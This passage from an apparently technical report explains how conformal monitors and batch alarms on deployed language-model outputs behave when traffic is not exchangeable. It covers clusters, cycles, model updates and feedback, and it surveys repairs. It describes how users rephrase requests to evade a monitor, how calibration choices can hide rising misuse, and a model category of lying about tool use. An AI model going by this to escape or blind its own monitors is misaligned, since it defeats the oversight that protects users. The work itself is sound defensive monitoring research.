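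Random sampling removes most of this problem for a large service. Suppose a day's traffic is a million outputs in 100,000 sessions of ten, and the operator draws 1,000 outputs at random. Each output in the batch shares its session with only 0.009 others on average, so the factor is 1.0045 and can be ignored. The factor of 5.5 applies if the operator takes 1,000 outputs in a row from a few sessions, or logs whole sessions. The operator can also give each session a single score, as Ward and colleagues did with each robot run, because successive moments within a run are correlated even if the runs are exchangeable.

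Random sampling doesn't help against a cluster that makes up a large share of the day's traffic. Hicke and Tomlinson searched the latest version of WildChat, which has 4.8 million conversations, for templates, defined as 500-character openings shared by at least 100 conversations. Templated conversations made up 39% of the data. The most common template, a prompt for the model to play a character in a chat group, appeared in about 200,000 conversations. Nine of the ten most common templates arrived mostly in short, intense spikes. WildChat offered free access to models, which probably attracted more scripts than a paid service would, but many commercial services also have customers who send automated requests.

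If all outputs from a template get nearly the same score, the monitor flags all of them or none, as with the script that repeats one request. A template that makes up 5% of today's traffic puts about 50 outputs into a random sample of 1,000. If the chance of a flag is 1%, the operator usually sees no flags from the template, but occasionally sees about 50 for what is effectively one event. This adds about 25 to the variance of the count, more than its original variance of 19.8.

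Overlap between scored items has the same effect. Suppose a monitor scores the last ten messages of a conversation each time a new message arrives. Successive windows share nine of their ten messages. If the score is a sum over independent messages, scores k steps apart have correlation (10 − k)/10, and over a long stretch the variance of their average is larger by a factor of

1 + 2 × (0.9 + 0.8 + … + 0.1) = 10

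A thousand such scores carry about as much information as a hundred independent ones. The reduction is less than tenfold for flags, because two similar scores can fall on different sides of the cutoff.

Han and colleagues tested the effect of overlapping forecasts in isolation. Their models predict 96 steps of a time series, and each forecast's score combines its errors over all 96 steps. A new forecast starts at every step, so successive scores share 95 of their 96 errors. In a simulation with no change, they ran a test martingale 60 times over 20,000 steps, with an alarm level that should produce at most three alarms. When each forecast had fresh random errors, two or three runs gave an alarm, depending on the random numbers used to break ties. When successive forecasts shared their errors, 58 or 59 runs did. The average score was the same in both cases, so dependence alone caused the difference.

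Using only every 96th score removed the overlap. Han and colleagues proved that the spaced scores are exchangeable again if the scorer knows the simulation's true parameters, which restores the guarantee. Spacing also reduced the alarms to a low level for a scorer that kept learning from the data, but they gave no proof for that case. Spacing discards 95 of every 96 scores, which slows the detection of real changes.

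### Daily and seasonal cycles

Suppose the flag rate is 0.8% on weekdays and 1.5% at weekends, when people use the service for different tasks. Over a full week the average is (5 × 0.8% + 2 × 1.5%) / 7 = 1%, so a calibration sample drawn from whole weeks gives the intended rate. But at 1,000 outputs a day, a weekday averages eight flags and a weekend day averages 15.

Across all days together, the mean count is still ten, but the differences between days add variance. The daily means, 8 on weekdays and 15 on weekends, have a variance of 10, which raises the standard deviation of the count from 4.4 to about 5.5. The count reaches the alarm threshold of 23 on about 0.15% of weekdays and about 11% of weekend days. That makes about 12 alarms a year instead of three or four, nearly all on a Saturday or Sunday.

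A calibration sample that covers only part of a cycle also shifts the mean. In *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow*, Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues (2026) monitored 58 pedestrian counters in Melbourne for signs of manipulation. They used data from July to December 2022 to set a conformal cutoff for a 1% flag rate, then applied it to every hour of 2023 and 2024. On this clean data the monitor flagged 2.4% of hours, and the rate varied between 1.1% and 4.1%. At 2.4%, a batch of 1,000 hours would average 24 flags, which is above the running example's alarm threshold. The calibration data included nothing from January to June, although the authors attribute the mismatch more generally to seasonal drift.

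The Texas crash data are a milder case. Rafe and Das calibrated on all months of 2022 and 2023 and then tracked the miss rate for the next 24 months. It averaged 10.0% and stayed within 0.9 percentage points of the target every month. But the new records were not exchangeable with the old ones. With about 49,000 records a month, chance alone would rarely move the rate by more than 0.3 points from the target, and several months differed by more than that. The distribution of the p-values also differed from uniform by up to 2.1 percentage points.

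Whether such a departure matters depends on the batch size. A difference of 0.9 points is more than six standard deviations for 49,000 records. In a batch of 1,000, it means nine misses more or fewer than the expected 100, which is about one standard deviation. An operator could treat the records in the smaller batch as exchangeable without much harm, but doing so with the larger batch would trigger alarms over a difference with almost no practical importance.

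Rafe and Das also ran a betting score that restarted every month, and it passed its limit of 100 in three of the 24 months. They suspected seasonal differences because the calibration sample pooled all months, so they repeated the test against the same calendar months of the calibration years. The score passed the limit again in all three months, so something other than the season must have differed, but they don't say what. The miss rate in those months stayed within 0.6 points of its target. They call the three months flags for review because this score has no known false-alarm rate.

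A cycle can also look like a cluster. In one of the series that Han and colleagues used, electricity consumption, the scores became similar again after 168 hourly steps, or one week. Spacing the scores 96 steps apart removes the overlap between forecasts but not this weekly pattern.

### A new model version, system prompt or tool

A new model version changes the outputs for everyone at once, and a new system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) or a new tool, such as web search, can do the same. The expected number of flags then jumps on the day of the release and stays at its new level.

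Small changes in the scores can change the flag rate substantially, because the cutoff lies in the tail. Suppose the normal scores follow a bell curve. If a new version raises them all by a tenth of a standard deviation, the flag rate goes from 1% to 1.3%. If it raises them by a quarter of a standard deviation, the rate goes to 1.9%, and the alarm goes off on about 27% of days. Lowering them by the same amount halves the rate to 0.5%. A shift of this size would be hard to see in a histogram of the scores. The change may be much larger when the monitor reads the model's internal state, because a new version may represent the same content differently, leaving the old cutoff without a clear meaning.

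For example, *WildChat* (2024), the paper that introduced the data set, tracks the monthly share of the chatbot's messages that automatic classifiers flagged as toxic. That share fell sharply after June 2023, and the paper attributes the fall mainly to a model update that OpenAI released on 27 June. The explanation is plausible, but the users may have changed at the same time, and a monthly rate can't separate the two effects. An operator can separate them by randomly assigning each of the same day's requests to the old or the new version.

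OpenAI has tried to predict such changes before releasing a model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how the company replays earlier conversations with a new model and measures how often it behaves undesirably. After the release, the company compares these rates with the rates in production. In a study of GPT-5.4, the replay correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall in 92% of cases where the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A baseline built from deliberately difficult prompts was right in 54% of them. OpenAI tracked 20 categories of behaviour, including lying about the use of tools.

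Predicting the level of a rate is harder. In a related test, OpenAI used conversations from WildChat in place of its own traffic and measured the results with the same safety systems as in production. 95% of the predictions were within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the production rate, which is a factor of 11 in either direction. OpenAI considers this surprisingly good, because the categories range from very common to extremely rare. But it is far too coarse for a batch alarm, which reacts when the count roughly doubles, because a prediction of ten flags would be compatible with anything from one to 110. The operator can therefore replay conversations to predict which way the count will move, but the new version needs its own calibration sample.

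A gradual release weakens the effect at first. If a tenth of the traffic goes to a version with a flag rate of 1.9%, the expected count is only 10.9. It climbs to 19 over the following days as the release proceeds. An operator who looks only at the count could mistake this rise for slow drift among users.

### Feedback from the monitor

Monitoring can also change the model's outputs. If the operator trains the model to avoid outputs like the flagged ones, later batches will contain fewer flags. The scores are then not exchangeable across batches, because earlier flags have changed the distribution of later scores.

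An operator who never retrains the model can still create feedback through the calibration sample. Suppose the operator replaces the sample every month with recent outputs, leaving out the flagged ones because they might not be normal. This removes the highest 1% of normal scores, so the new cutoff is too low and the flag rate rises to 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%. At the next replacement the operator leaves out that larger share, and the rate rises to 2.97%. After twelve replacements it is 1 − 0.99¹³, or about 12%. The expected count grows from 10 to more than 120, although the traffic hasn't changed. To avoid this, the operator needs someone to review the flagged outputs and put the normal ones back in the sample.

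Han and colleagues studied a system with tighter feedback. Three ready-made forecasting models stayed fixed, while an adapter corrected their forecasts using the latest errors. The monitor used the same errors as its scores, and an alarm made the adapter reset part of what it had learned. They tested the system on five public series covering weather, road traffic, electricity consumption and electrical transformers.

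Without artificial corruption of the data, the monitor raised at least one alarm in each of the 135 runs. Han and colleagues then replayed the scores from a related set of 180 runs through a standard test martingale without resets. If the scores had been exchangeable, at most nine runs would have raised an alarm on average, but all 180 did.

A simulation shows one way learning can cause this. While the adapter was learning how noisy the data were, the average score climbed from 90.2 to 96.1. Each new score therefore tended to be higher than the ones before it, and this rise set off the monitor's alarms without a change in the data. All eleven versions of the system that learned the noise level gave alarms in 60 of 60 runs, while eight versions that kept it fixed gave alarms in one to three runs. A longer warm-up before monitoring eliminated the alarms.

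On the real series, however, all 45 runs still gave alarms when the noise level was fixed. So did all 45 runs that used only the errors of the fixed forecasting models, with no adapter. The data therefore had enough dependence of their own to cause alarms without the feedback. Using only every 96th score cut the share of series with an alarm from about 65% to about 4%, which suggests that much of the dependence came from the overlap between forecasts. These results are not proof, though, because nobody knows which changes in the real series were genuine.

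Feedback also had the opposite effect. When Han and colleagues added a lasting change to the data, the adapter absorbed it within 96 steps, and its errors looked normal again. A detector applied to the adapter's errors found none of the 45 changes within 960 steps. The same kind of detector, applied to the errors of the fixed models, found 28 of them and raised no alarms on the 45 unchanged series. A system that keeps learning can therefore hide a change from a monitor that uses only its current errors. Also scoring the traffic with a fixed copy of the model would probably preserve the signal, but it would require running two models.

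The response to an alarm can do more damage than the change. With the full response and errors available immediately, forecasts went badly out of control in 60 of 450 runs. When Han and colleagues removed only the reset, this happened in one run of 450. A language-model operator who automatically retrains or restricts a model after each alarm should expect some of these interventions to be unnecessary, and should know how much harm an unnecessary one can do.

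### People who adapt to the monitor

Most users seem to adapt slowly. In the Copilot data, individual users' messages became only 6% to 10% more complex over their recorded use, while the change in the population was about three times as large. Seegmiller and Preum read 30 pairs of WildChat prompts from different periods and found that the later ones tended to be longer and to give more explicit instructions. This kind of learning moves the mean gradually, as a change in the mix does.

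People who want to avoid a monitor have a stronger reason to change their requests. Someone whose request the system refuses may try several variations, which adds flags in clusters and raises the count. Those who find a wording that scores lower then drop out of the count, although their aims are the same. Even if half of the usual flags disappear, the alarm for unusually low counts will rarely go off.

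The operator can't tell from a falling count whether misuse has declined or has become harder to detect. Assuming a probability law for the scores doesn't help, because their distribution now depends on what people know about the monitor and how hard they try to evade it. No one outside the company sees an alarm on a daily count, so it gives people less to react to than a refusal does. But the false-alarm rate of 0.96% still applies only to days when nobody's behaviour depends on the monitor.

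### What an alarm shows

A batch alarm tests only for exchangeability, which new customers, a long weekend or a better model version can break as easily as an attack can. Alarms with these causes are strictly speaking correct, because exchangeability did fail, but the operator usually wants to detect something else, such as an attack.

The pedestrian counters in Melbourne are the clearest example. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues also applied their cutoff to the first month of the pandemic, when the number of people on the streets fell by about 90%. The monitor flagged 68% of all hours. The researchers had added no false data, so the flags came from the real drop in pedestrians. They point out that in the first days nobody could have distinguished this drop from coordinated manipulation of the counters from the monitor's data alone.

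The number of alarms that indicate harm depends on how often each kind of day occurs. The table uses invented numbers of days and the alarm rates calculated above for a threshold of 23.

| Kind of day | Days in 1,000 | Chance of an alarm | Expected alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchangeable with the calibration sample | 880 | 0.96% | 8.4 |
| More programmers than before | 90 | 6% | 5.4 |
| New version that raises all scores slightly | 20 | 27% | 5.4 |
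| 13 harmful outputs, all flagged | 10 | 49% | 4.9 |

Of about 24 alarms, nearly two-thirds reflect a real change, but only one in five comes from a day with harmful outputs. A larger calibration sample would allow a lower threshold, so the operator would catch more of the harmful days but also investigate more of the harmless changes.

Tests of published monitors seldom include harmless changes, such as a new customer or a new language. In one of Leong's experiments with classifiers for harmful text, the monitor detected 91.5% of 800 artificial shifts. It also gave an alarm on 5.6% of matching streams without a shift (2.0% to 9.5% across the four classifiers). At these rates, if one stream in 50 shifted, three-quarters of the alarms would come from streams without a shift. Adding a control group of harmless shifts would show how many of the alarms from streams that did shift deserve attention.

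After an alarm, the operator can narrow down the cause by splitting the count by user group, conversation and time. If each user group still has its old flag rate, the mix of users has changed. Thirty flags from only three conversations suggest a cluster. If they come from thirty separate conversations that began within an hour of a release, the new version is a likely cause. To check for a weekly cycle, the operator can compare today's count with counts from the same weekday in earlier weeks. These checks identify what changed, but someone has to read the flagged outputs to find out whether they are harmful.

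## What can still be guaranteed without exchangeability

When live traffic is not exchangeable with the calibration sample, the urn's law no longer gives the false-alarm rate. An operator can try to limit how much a small departure from exchangeability changes that rate, or change the procedure so that exchangeability holds for larger units, such as sessions or whole days.

### The worst case for one output

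Total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions P and Q are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, use it to bound the error rate of a single prediction, whatever the reason exchangeability fails. In terms of flags, let S be the row of n calibration scores followed by the new score, and let Sⁱ be the same row after the new score and the i-th calibration score trade places. Then

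P(flag) ≤ α + [TV(S, S¹) + TV(S, S²) + … + TV(S, Sⁿ)] / (n + 1)

If the scores are exchangeable, a swap changes nothing and the extra term is zero.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also give this proof. In the running example, the monitor flags the new output if the last place in the row holds one of the ten highest scores. By the definition of total variation, this event is at most TV(S, Sⁱ) more likely in S than in Sⁱ. The last place in Sⁱ holds calibration score i, so the event's probability in Sⁱ is the probability that score i is among the ten highest. Exactly ten of the 1,000 scores are among the ten highest, so this probability averages 1% over all the scores. The flag rate is therefore at most 1% plus the average of the distances TV(S, Sⁱ).

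If the scores are independent and the calibration scores all come from one distribution, the flag rate rises by at most ε, the distance between the calibration and live distributions. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) gives this bound and notes that estimating ε is impractical without the densities of the two distributions. An operator therefore usually has to assume a value for ε.

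The bound is also loose. In the earlier example, programmers' share of the traffic grew from 2% to 10%. That moves the distribution by up to 8 percentage points, so the bound allows a flag rate of up to 9%, while the true rate was 1.33%. Total variation includes every difference between the two kinds of traffic, even those unrelated to high scores. Barber and colleagues reduce the problem by comparing the scores instead of the raw data. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which depends only on events of the form "the score is at most x" and is often much smaller.

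### From one output to a batch

If the distribution of each output in a batch of m outputs changes by at most ε, the expected number of flags changes by at most mε. With 1,000 outputs and an ε of 0.001, the expected number could rise from 10 to at most 11.

The false-alarm rate is harder to bound. The general method compares the whole batch with a normal one, and the chance that at least one output differs can be as high as mε. This gives

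false-alarm rate ≤ 0.96% + mε

which is more than 100% here, and so useless, although the mean has moved by only one flag. If the changes are independent, the chance that any output differs is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%, which is hardly better. The method treats the batch as lost once a single output differs, whereas an alarm takes 23 flags.

If an operator can assume that the live outputs are independent draws from one distribution, fixing the cutoff first gives a much better answer. For any cutoff, the live flag rate is at most 0.1 percentage points above the rate for the calibration traffic. In the worst case, one output in 1,000 comes from a source whose outputs are always flagged, and the false-alarm rate at a threshold of 23 rises from 0.96% to about 1.5%.

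The same ε can do more damage if the changes fall on the same days. Suppose that on one day in 18, 18 outputs that always get a flag replace ordinary ones at random positions in the batch. Each output still changes with a probability of only 0.001, but the alarm goes off on about 90% of those days, and the overall alarm rate rises to about 6%. To set a threshold, the operator therefore needs to know whether the changes cluster, as well as a limit on how much each output changes.

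### Gazin's limit law under a shift

Gazin extends the limit law for the flagged share to the case where calibration scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution and live scores are independent draws from another. Take the score that a calibration output exceeds with probability α, and let G(α) be the probability that a live output exceeds it. As both samples grow, the flagged share approaches G(α) instead of α. For large samples, the theorem gives

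variance of the flagged share ≈ G(α)(1 − G(α)) / m + [G′(α)]² × α(1 − α) / n

The first term comes from the batch and the second from the calibration sample. The slope G′(α) measures how much a small error in the cutoff changes the live flag rate. Without a shift, G(α) = α and the slope is 1.

For the new model version that raises bell-curved scores by a quarter of a standard deviation, G(1%) is 1.9% and the slope is 1.73. The number of flags has a mean of 19 and a standard deviation of 7.0, compared with 10 and 4.4 before the change. About 60% of the variance comes from the calibration sample, because the slope magnifies any error in the cutoff. A larger batch reduces only the other 40%.

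The law describes the effect of a known shift, but an operator can also use it to decide how much shift to tolerate. Suppose the operator accepts that the live flag rate of normal traffic may be a third above the nominal rate at every cutoff. The operator must then raise the threshold from 23 to 30 to keep false alarms below 1%. With this higher threshold, a day without shift needs about 20 novel outputs, instead of 13, for an even chance of an alarm.

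### Dependent outputs

Scores can also depend on each other while their distribution stays the same. Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data*, study series in which this dependence fades as the scores get further apart in time. They measure the dependence between two stretches of the series, a steps apart, by β(a), the total variation distance between their joint distribution and the one they would have if they were independent.

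Their proof cuts each sample into blocks and treats blocks that are far enough apart as independent, at a price that grows with β(a) and the number of blocks. For the share of errors in a test sample, which corresponds to the flagged share of a batch, this gives

P(flagged share ≤ α + ε_cal + ε_test) ≥ 1 − δ_cal − δ_test

The two margins ε cover the variation in the calibration sample and the batch, and the two δs are the probabilities that the variation exceeds these margins. If the dependence fades quickly enough, the margins shrink at the same rate as for independent data, so the flagged share of a long series is still close to α.

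That is reassuring for very large samples but doesn't help set an alarm threshold in the running example. With each δ at 0.5%, each margin is 5.5 percentage points for fully independent data and wider for dependent data. Even with independent data, the guarantee allows about 120 flags, while the exact law puts the threshold at 23.

The chance that a single output is flagged is much less sensitive to dependence. Oliveira and colleagues simulated a series in which each value was λ times the previous one plus fresh noise, and built prediction intervals meant to contain 90% of new values. The intervals contained more than 89% for λ up to 0.99, and the share fell far below 90% only when λ reached 0.999.

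Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, explain why the loss is so small. The earlier bound by Barber and colleagues swaps one old score with the newest one. In a time series each score resembles its neighbours, so such a swap is easy to detect and the distances in the bound are large. Barber and Pananjady instead delete a stretch of the series and exchange the two long pieces that remain, which keeps most neighbours together. For dependence that lasts about t steps, they show a loss of order t/n, compared with the square root of t/n in the bound by Oliveira and colleagues. With t at 10 and 999 calibration scores, that is about one percentage point instead of ten, up to constant factors.

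Even so, an increase of one percentage point would double a flag rate of 1%. Clusters of flagged outputs also widen the spread of the count, so a batch alarm can be unreliable even when the average is correct.

### Weighting the calibration scores

If the operator knows how the traffic has changed, the calibration sample can be adjusted to match. Tibshirani and colleagues proposed this in 2019 for cases where the inputs change but the distribution of outputs for any given input does not. Each calibration output gets a weight w, the density of its input in today's traffic divided by the density in the calibration traffic. The weighted p-value is

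p = (w of the new output + total w of calibration outputs scoring at least as high) / (w of the new output + total w of all calibration outputs)

In the example with programmers, their outputs get a weight of 0.10 / 0.02 = 5 and all others get a weight of 0.90 / 0.98 = 0.92. Suppose one of today's outputs, from a user who isn't a programmer, scores 0.83, and four of the six calibration outputs that score at least as high came from programmers. The monitor would flag this output using the ordinary p-value of 0.007, but not using the weighted p-value, which is (0.92 + 4 × 5 + 2 × 0.92) / 1,000, or about 0.023.

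Weighting makes the cutoff less precise because it now depends heavily on about 20 programmers' outputs. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) gives the variance. If both groups' flag rates fall in proportion as the cutoff rises, the weighted cutoff is about as uncertain as one from 410 unweighted scores. The alarm threshold then rises from 23 to about 28. This threshold is approximate because the distribution of the count now depends on the shift.

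Pournaderi also proves that the error shrinks like one over the square root of n only if the average squared weight is finite. That average is 1.33 in the example. It can be infinite if a few kinds of input are vastly more common today than in the calibration traffic, and additional calibration scores then help much less. Weighting fails altogether for inputs that the calibration traffic never contained, such as a service's first conversations in Portuguese when the calibration traffic was all in English. Hennhöfer and colleagues state as a condition of the method that the calibration traffic must cover such inputs.

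In practice, operators have to estimate the weights, often with a classifier trained to distinguish old inputs from new ones. Gazin gives an example of what happens when the weights are wrong. Scores follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 in calibration and 1/3 in live traffic. The correct weight for a score x is e^(−2x), and Gazin studies weights of the form e^(−(2+Δ)x), where Δ is the error. The flagged share then approaches α^(3/(3+Δ)). With an α of 1% and a Δ of 0.5, that is 1.9%, so this moderate error nearly doubles the flag rate. Without weights, the share would be one in a million.

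Weighting by inputs can hide a rise in the misuse a monitor is meant to detect, because the weights cancel any change in what people ask for, as long as the calibration traffic contained some similar requests. If requests for malware become ten times as common, they get a weight of ten and the expected flag rate returns to 1%. An operator should therefore weight only by features whose changes are harmless, such as the customer's industry.

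### Weighted martingales

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines weighting with test martingales, so that the monitor adapts to harmless changes in the inputs but still raises an alarm for other changes. The monitor starts with equal weights. A second martingale tracks only the inputs, and when it detects a change, a classifier begins to estimate the weights. An alarm from the weighted martingale means that the weights are wrong or that the relation between inputs and outputs has changed. If the second martingale has stayed low, a change in that relation is the more likely explanation.

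One test used survey data on medical spending, with the mix of people changed after 500 new cases. The prediction intervals still met or exceeded their 90% coverage target. On average over 200 runs, the ordinary martingale's wealth passed its alarm limit, while the weighted martingale's did not. In another test, on brightened photographs, the weighted martingale raised no alarm under mild or medium corruption, but did when the corruption was severe and only 30% of the images were clean.

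The main theorem had an error in the first four versions of the paper, which Prinster and colleagues corrected after finding a counterexample with three observations. The theorem now allows a new observation to depend on which values came before it, but not on their order. Messages in a conversation violate this condition because each depends most on the one before it. Once weighting begins, the system ranks all new scores against a fixed calibration set to save computation. Ville's inequality then doesn't strictly apply, as with any fixed calibration sample.

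### Separate calibration by group

A simpler way to handle a changing mix is to give each user group or type of task its own calibration sample. This requires exchangeability only within each group. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) applies the usual ranking argument to each group and concludes that each group's flag rate is at most α.

With a separate sample for each group, the average number of flagged outputs no longer depends on the mix of groups. Suppose the operator has 999 scores from programmers and 999 from everyone else, and today's batch contains 100 outputs from programmers and 900 from everyone else. Adding the variances of the two counts gives a standard deviation of 4.2, and the threshold for the total stays at 23. One of Rafe and Das's models missed drivers without seat belts 62.6% of the time, and a separate sample for these drivers would similarly bring their miss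 rate close to the intended 10%.

Calibrating each group separately requires more data. With an α of 1%, every group needs at least 99 calibration scores before the monitor can flag anything in it. A random sample of 999 outputs contains only about 20 from programmers, so the operator has to sample small groups more heavily. If outputs within a group also depend on each other, small groups need even more data. For such data, *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data* (2022), an earlier version of the work by Oliveira and colleagues, has a margin proportional to 1/γ, where γ is the share of the data in the smallest group. For a group with 2% of the traffic, that factor is 50.

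Calibrating by group also hides changes in the mix of tasks. If a suspicious kind of task grows from 2% to 50% of the traffic, the expected number of flags is still ten. The operator can find such a change by counting the tasks of each kind, which doesn't require a monitor score.

### One output per session

When outputs are clustered by session, the operator can draw one at random from each session, in both the calibration sample and the batch. If the sessions are exchangeable, so are the drawn outputs, however strongly the outputs within a session depend on each other. If one person has many sessions, the operator should draw one output per person instead.

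A batch of 1,000 now requires 1,000 sessions, and the result describes the average session instead of the average output. Suppose 99 of every 100 sessions have one output and the other has 100. The long sessions produce about half the outputs but make up only 1% of the sample. If misuse happens mostly in long sessions, the sample will rarely include it. The operator could instead score each session by its highest-scoring output, which keeps rare events in the data but makes long sessions more likely to be flagged. Neither choice helps if something like a news event affects all of a day's sessions.

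### Recent data as the calibration sample

For gradual drift, Barber and colleagues give recent calibration scores more weight, for example ρ for the latest, ρ² for the one before, and so on. Unlike density ratios, these weights are fixed in advance and require no knowledge of the shift. The guarantee still holds if the data turn out to be exchangeable.

With ρ at 0.999 and a long log, the weights sum to about 999, so the smallest possible p-value is still 0.001. The weighted average age of the scores is about 1,000 outputs, or one day in the running example. If outputs are independent and their distribution moves by at most 0.001 per day, the bound limits the chance that a new output is flagged to about 1.2%. Barber and colleagues tested the approach on Australian electricity data. The coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below the 90% target for a long stretch, while that of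 the weighted intervals stayed close to it.

For a change alarm, however, following the data is a drawback, because the calibration sample soon includes the change it should help detect. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) calls this "test-time contamination". Suppose an operator always calibrates on yesterday's outputs, and each day's batch contains two more novel outputs than the last, all scoring above every normal one. On day 50 the batch contains 100 novel outputs, but the expected number of flags is only 10.2 because yesterday's sample already had 98. With a calibration sample from before the change, the monitor would flag about 109.

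An operator can keep an old sample as well as a recent one. Comparing live data with the recent sample reveals sudden changes, and comparing them with the old one reveals slow changes but also raises more alarms about harmless drift. For martingales, *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) offers a remedy much like the earlier bet with the urn's odds. Its limit on false alarms holds only if normal live data are still exchangeable with the historical data.

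### Ranking whole days

Another way to handle dependence is to treat each day as a single item. The operator keeps one cutoff, counts the flags on each of N past days, and ranks today's count among them:

p = (1 + number of past days with at least as many flags) / (N + 1)

If today's count is exchangeable with the past ones, an alarm that goes off when the p-value is at most 1% will be false on at most 1% of days. This holds however the outputs within a day depend on each other. The past counts already reflect any clusters that occur on ordinary days, so the operator doesn't need to model sessions or templates.

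The method needs at least 99 past days. With exactly 99, it raises an alarm only if today's count is higher than all of them. But the past counts show whether the cutoff is too low, while the urn's law can only average over the possible flag rates. If the true flag rate is 1% and outputs are independent, the highest of 99 normal counts is typically 18 or 19, so today's 21 flags would usually raise an alarm. If the true rate is 1.57%, the highest count is typically 26, and 21 flags would almost never raise one. With the threshold of 23, the batch passes in both cases.

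The bound by Barber and colleagues is also more useful here because it applies to a day as a single item and has no factor m. If days are independent and today's mean rises from 10 to 11, the distribution of the count shifts by about 12 percentage points. The false-alarm rate is then at most 13%, whereas the bound for individual outputs was more than 100%.

But days have to be exchangeable, and often they aren't. In the earlier weekly cycle, with eight flags on weekdays and 15 at weekends, nearly all false alarms would fall on weekends, affecting up to about one weekend day in 30. Comparing Saturdays only with Saturdays removes this effect but requires almost two years of data, during which the model and its users will probably change. Using hourly batches would provide 99 past batches in about four days, but consecutive hours share users and events, and traffic at 3 a.m. differs from traffic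 at noon.

### Tracking errors instead of scores

All these repairs test whether the traffic has changed. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), Podkopaev and Ramdas instead test whether the model has become worse. Shekhar and Ramdas describe the aim in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) as raising an alarm only when a change increases the model's average loss sufficiently above its original level. A new group of customers then causes no alarm if the model serves them as well as it serves the others.

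Measuring the rate of wrong or harmful outputs directly requires people to label them. If reviewers label a random sample of each day's outputs, the estimated rate is valid whatever happens to the monitor scores. But detecting a change in a rare harm takes many reviews. If the harmful share doubles from 0.2% to 0.4%, the expected number of harmful outputs among 5,000 reviewed rises from 10 to 20. At 100 reviews a day, reviewing 5,000 outputs takes 50 days.

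Prinster and colleagues compared how quickly weighted martingales and the methods by Podkopaev and Ramdas detected a change in the relation between inputs and answers. Both approaches had access to the true answers. The table gives the average number of cases until an alarm, over 200 runs.

| Data set | Martingale, 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm | Error tracking, same limit | Martingale with restarts | Error tracking for change detection |
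|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The last two columns use the weaker guarantee, an average run length of 20,000 cases. Tracking errors was three to five times slower than the martingales under the strict guarantee. Under the weaker one, it was about as fast on two of the three data sets, although its computing time grows with the square of the number of cases. Part of the difference is probably because the martingales use the size of each prediction error, while the error-tracking method uses only whether the answer fell outside its interval.

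Without labels, an operator has to rely on a substitute. According to Han and colleagues' summary, Amoukou and colleagues (2024) use a second model to estimate the first model's errors. This costs far less than human review, but the second model has to stay accurate under the same changes it is supposed to judge. A language-model operator using an automated grader would face the same problem, and would still need people to check a random sample of the grades.
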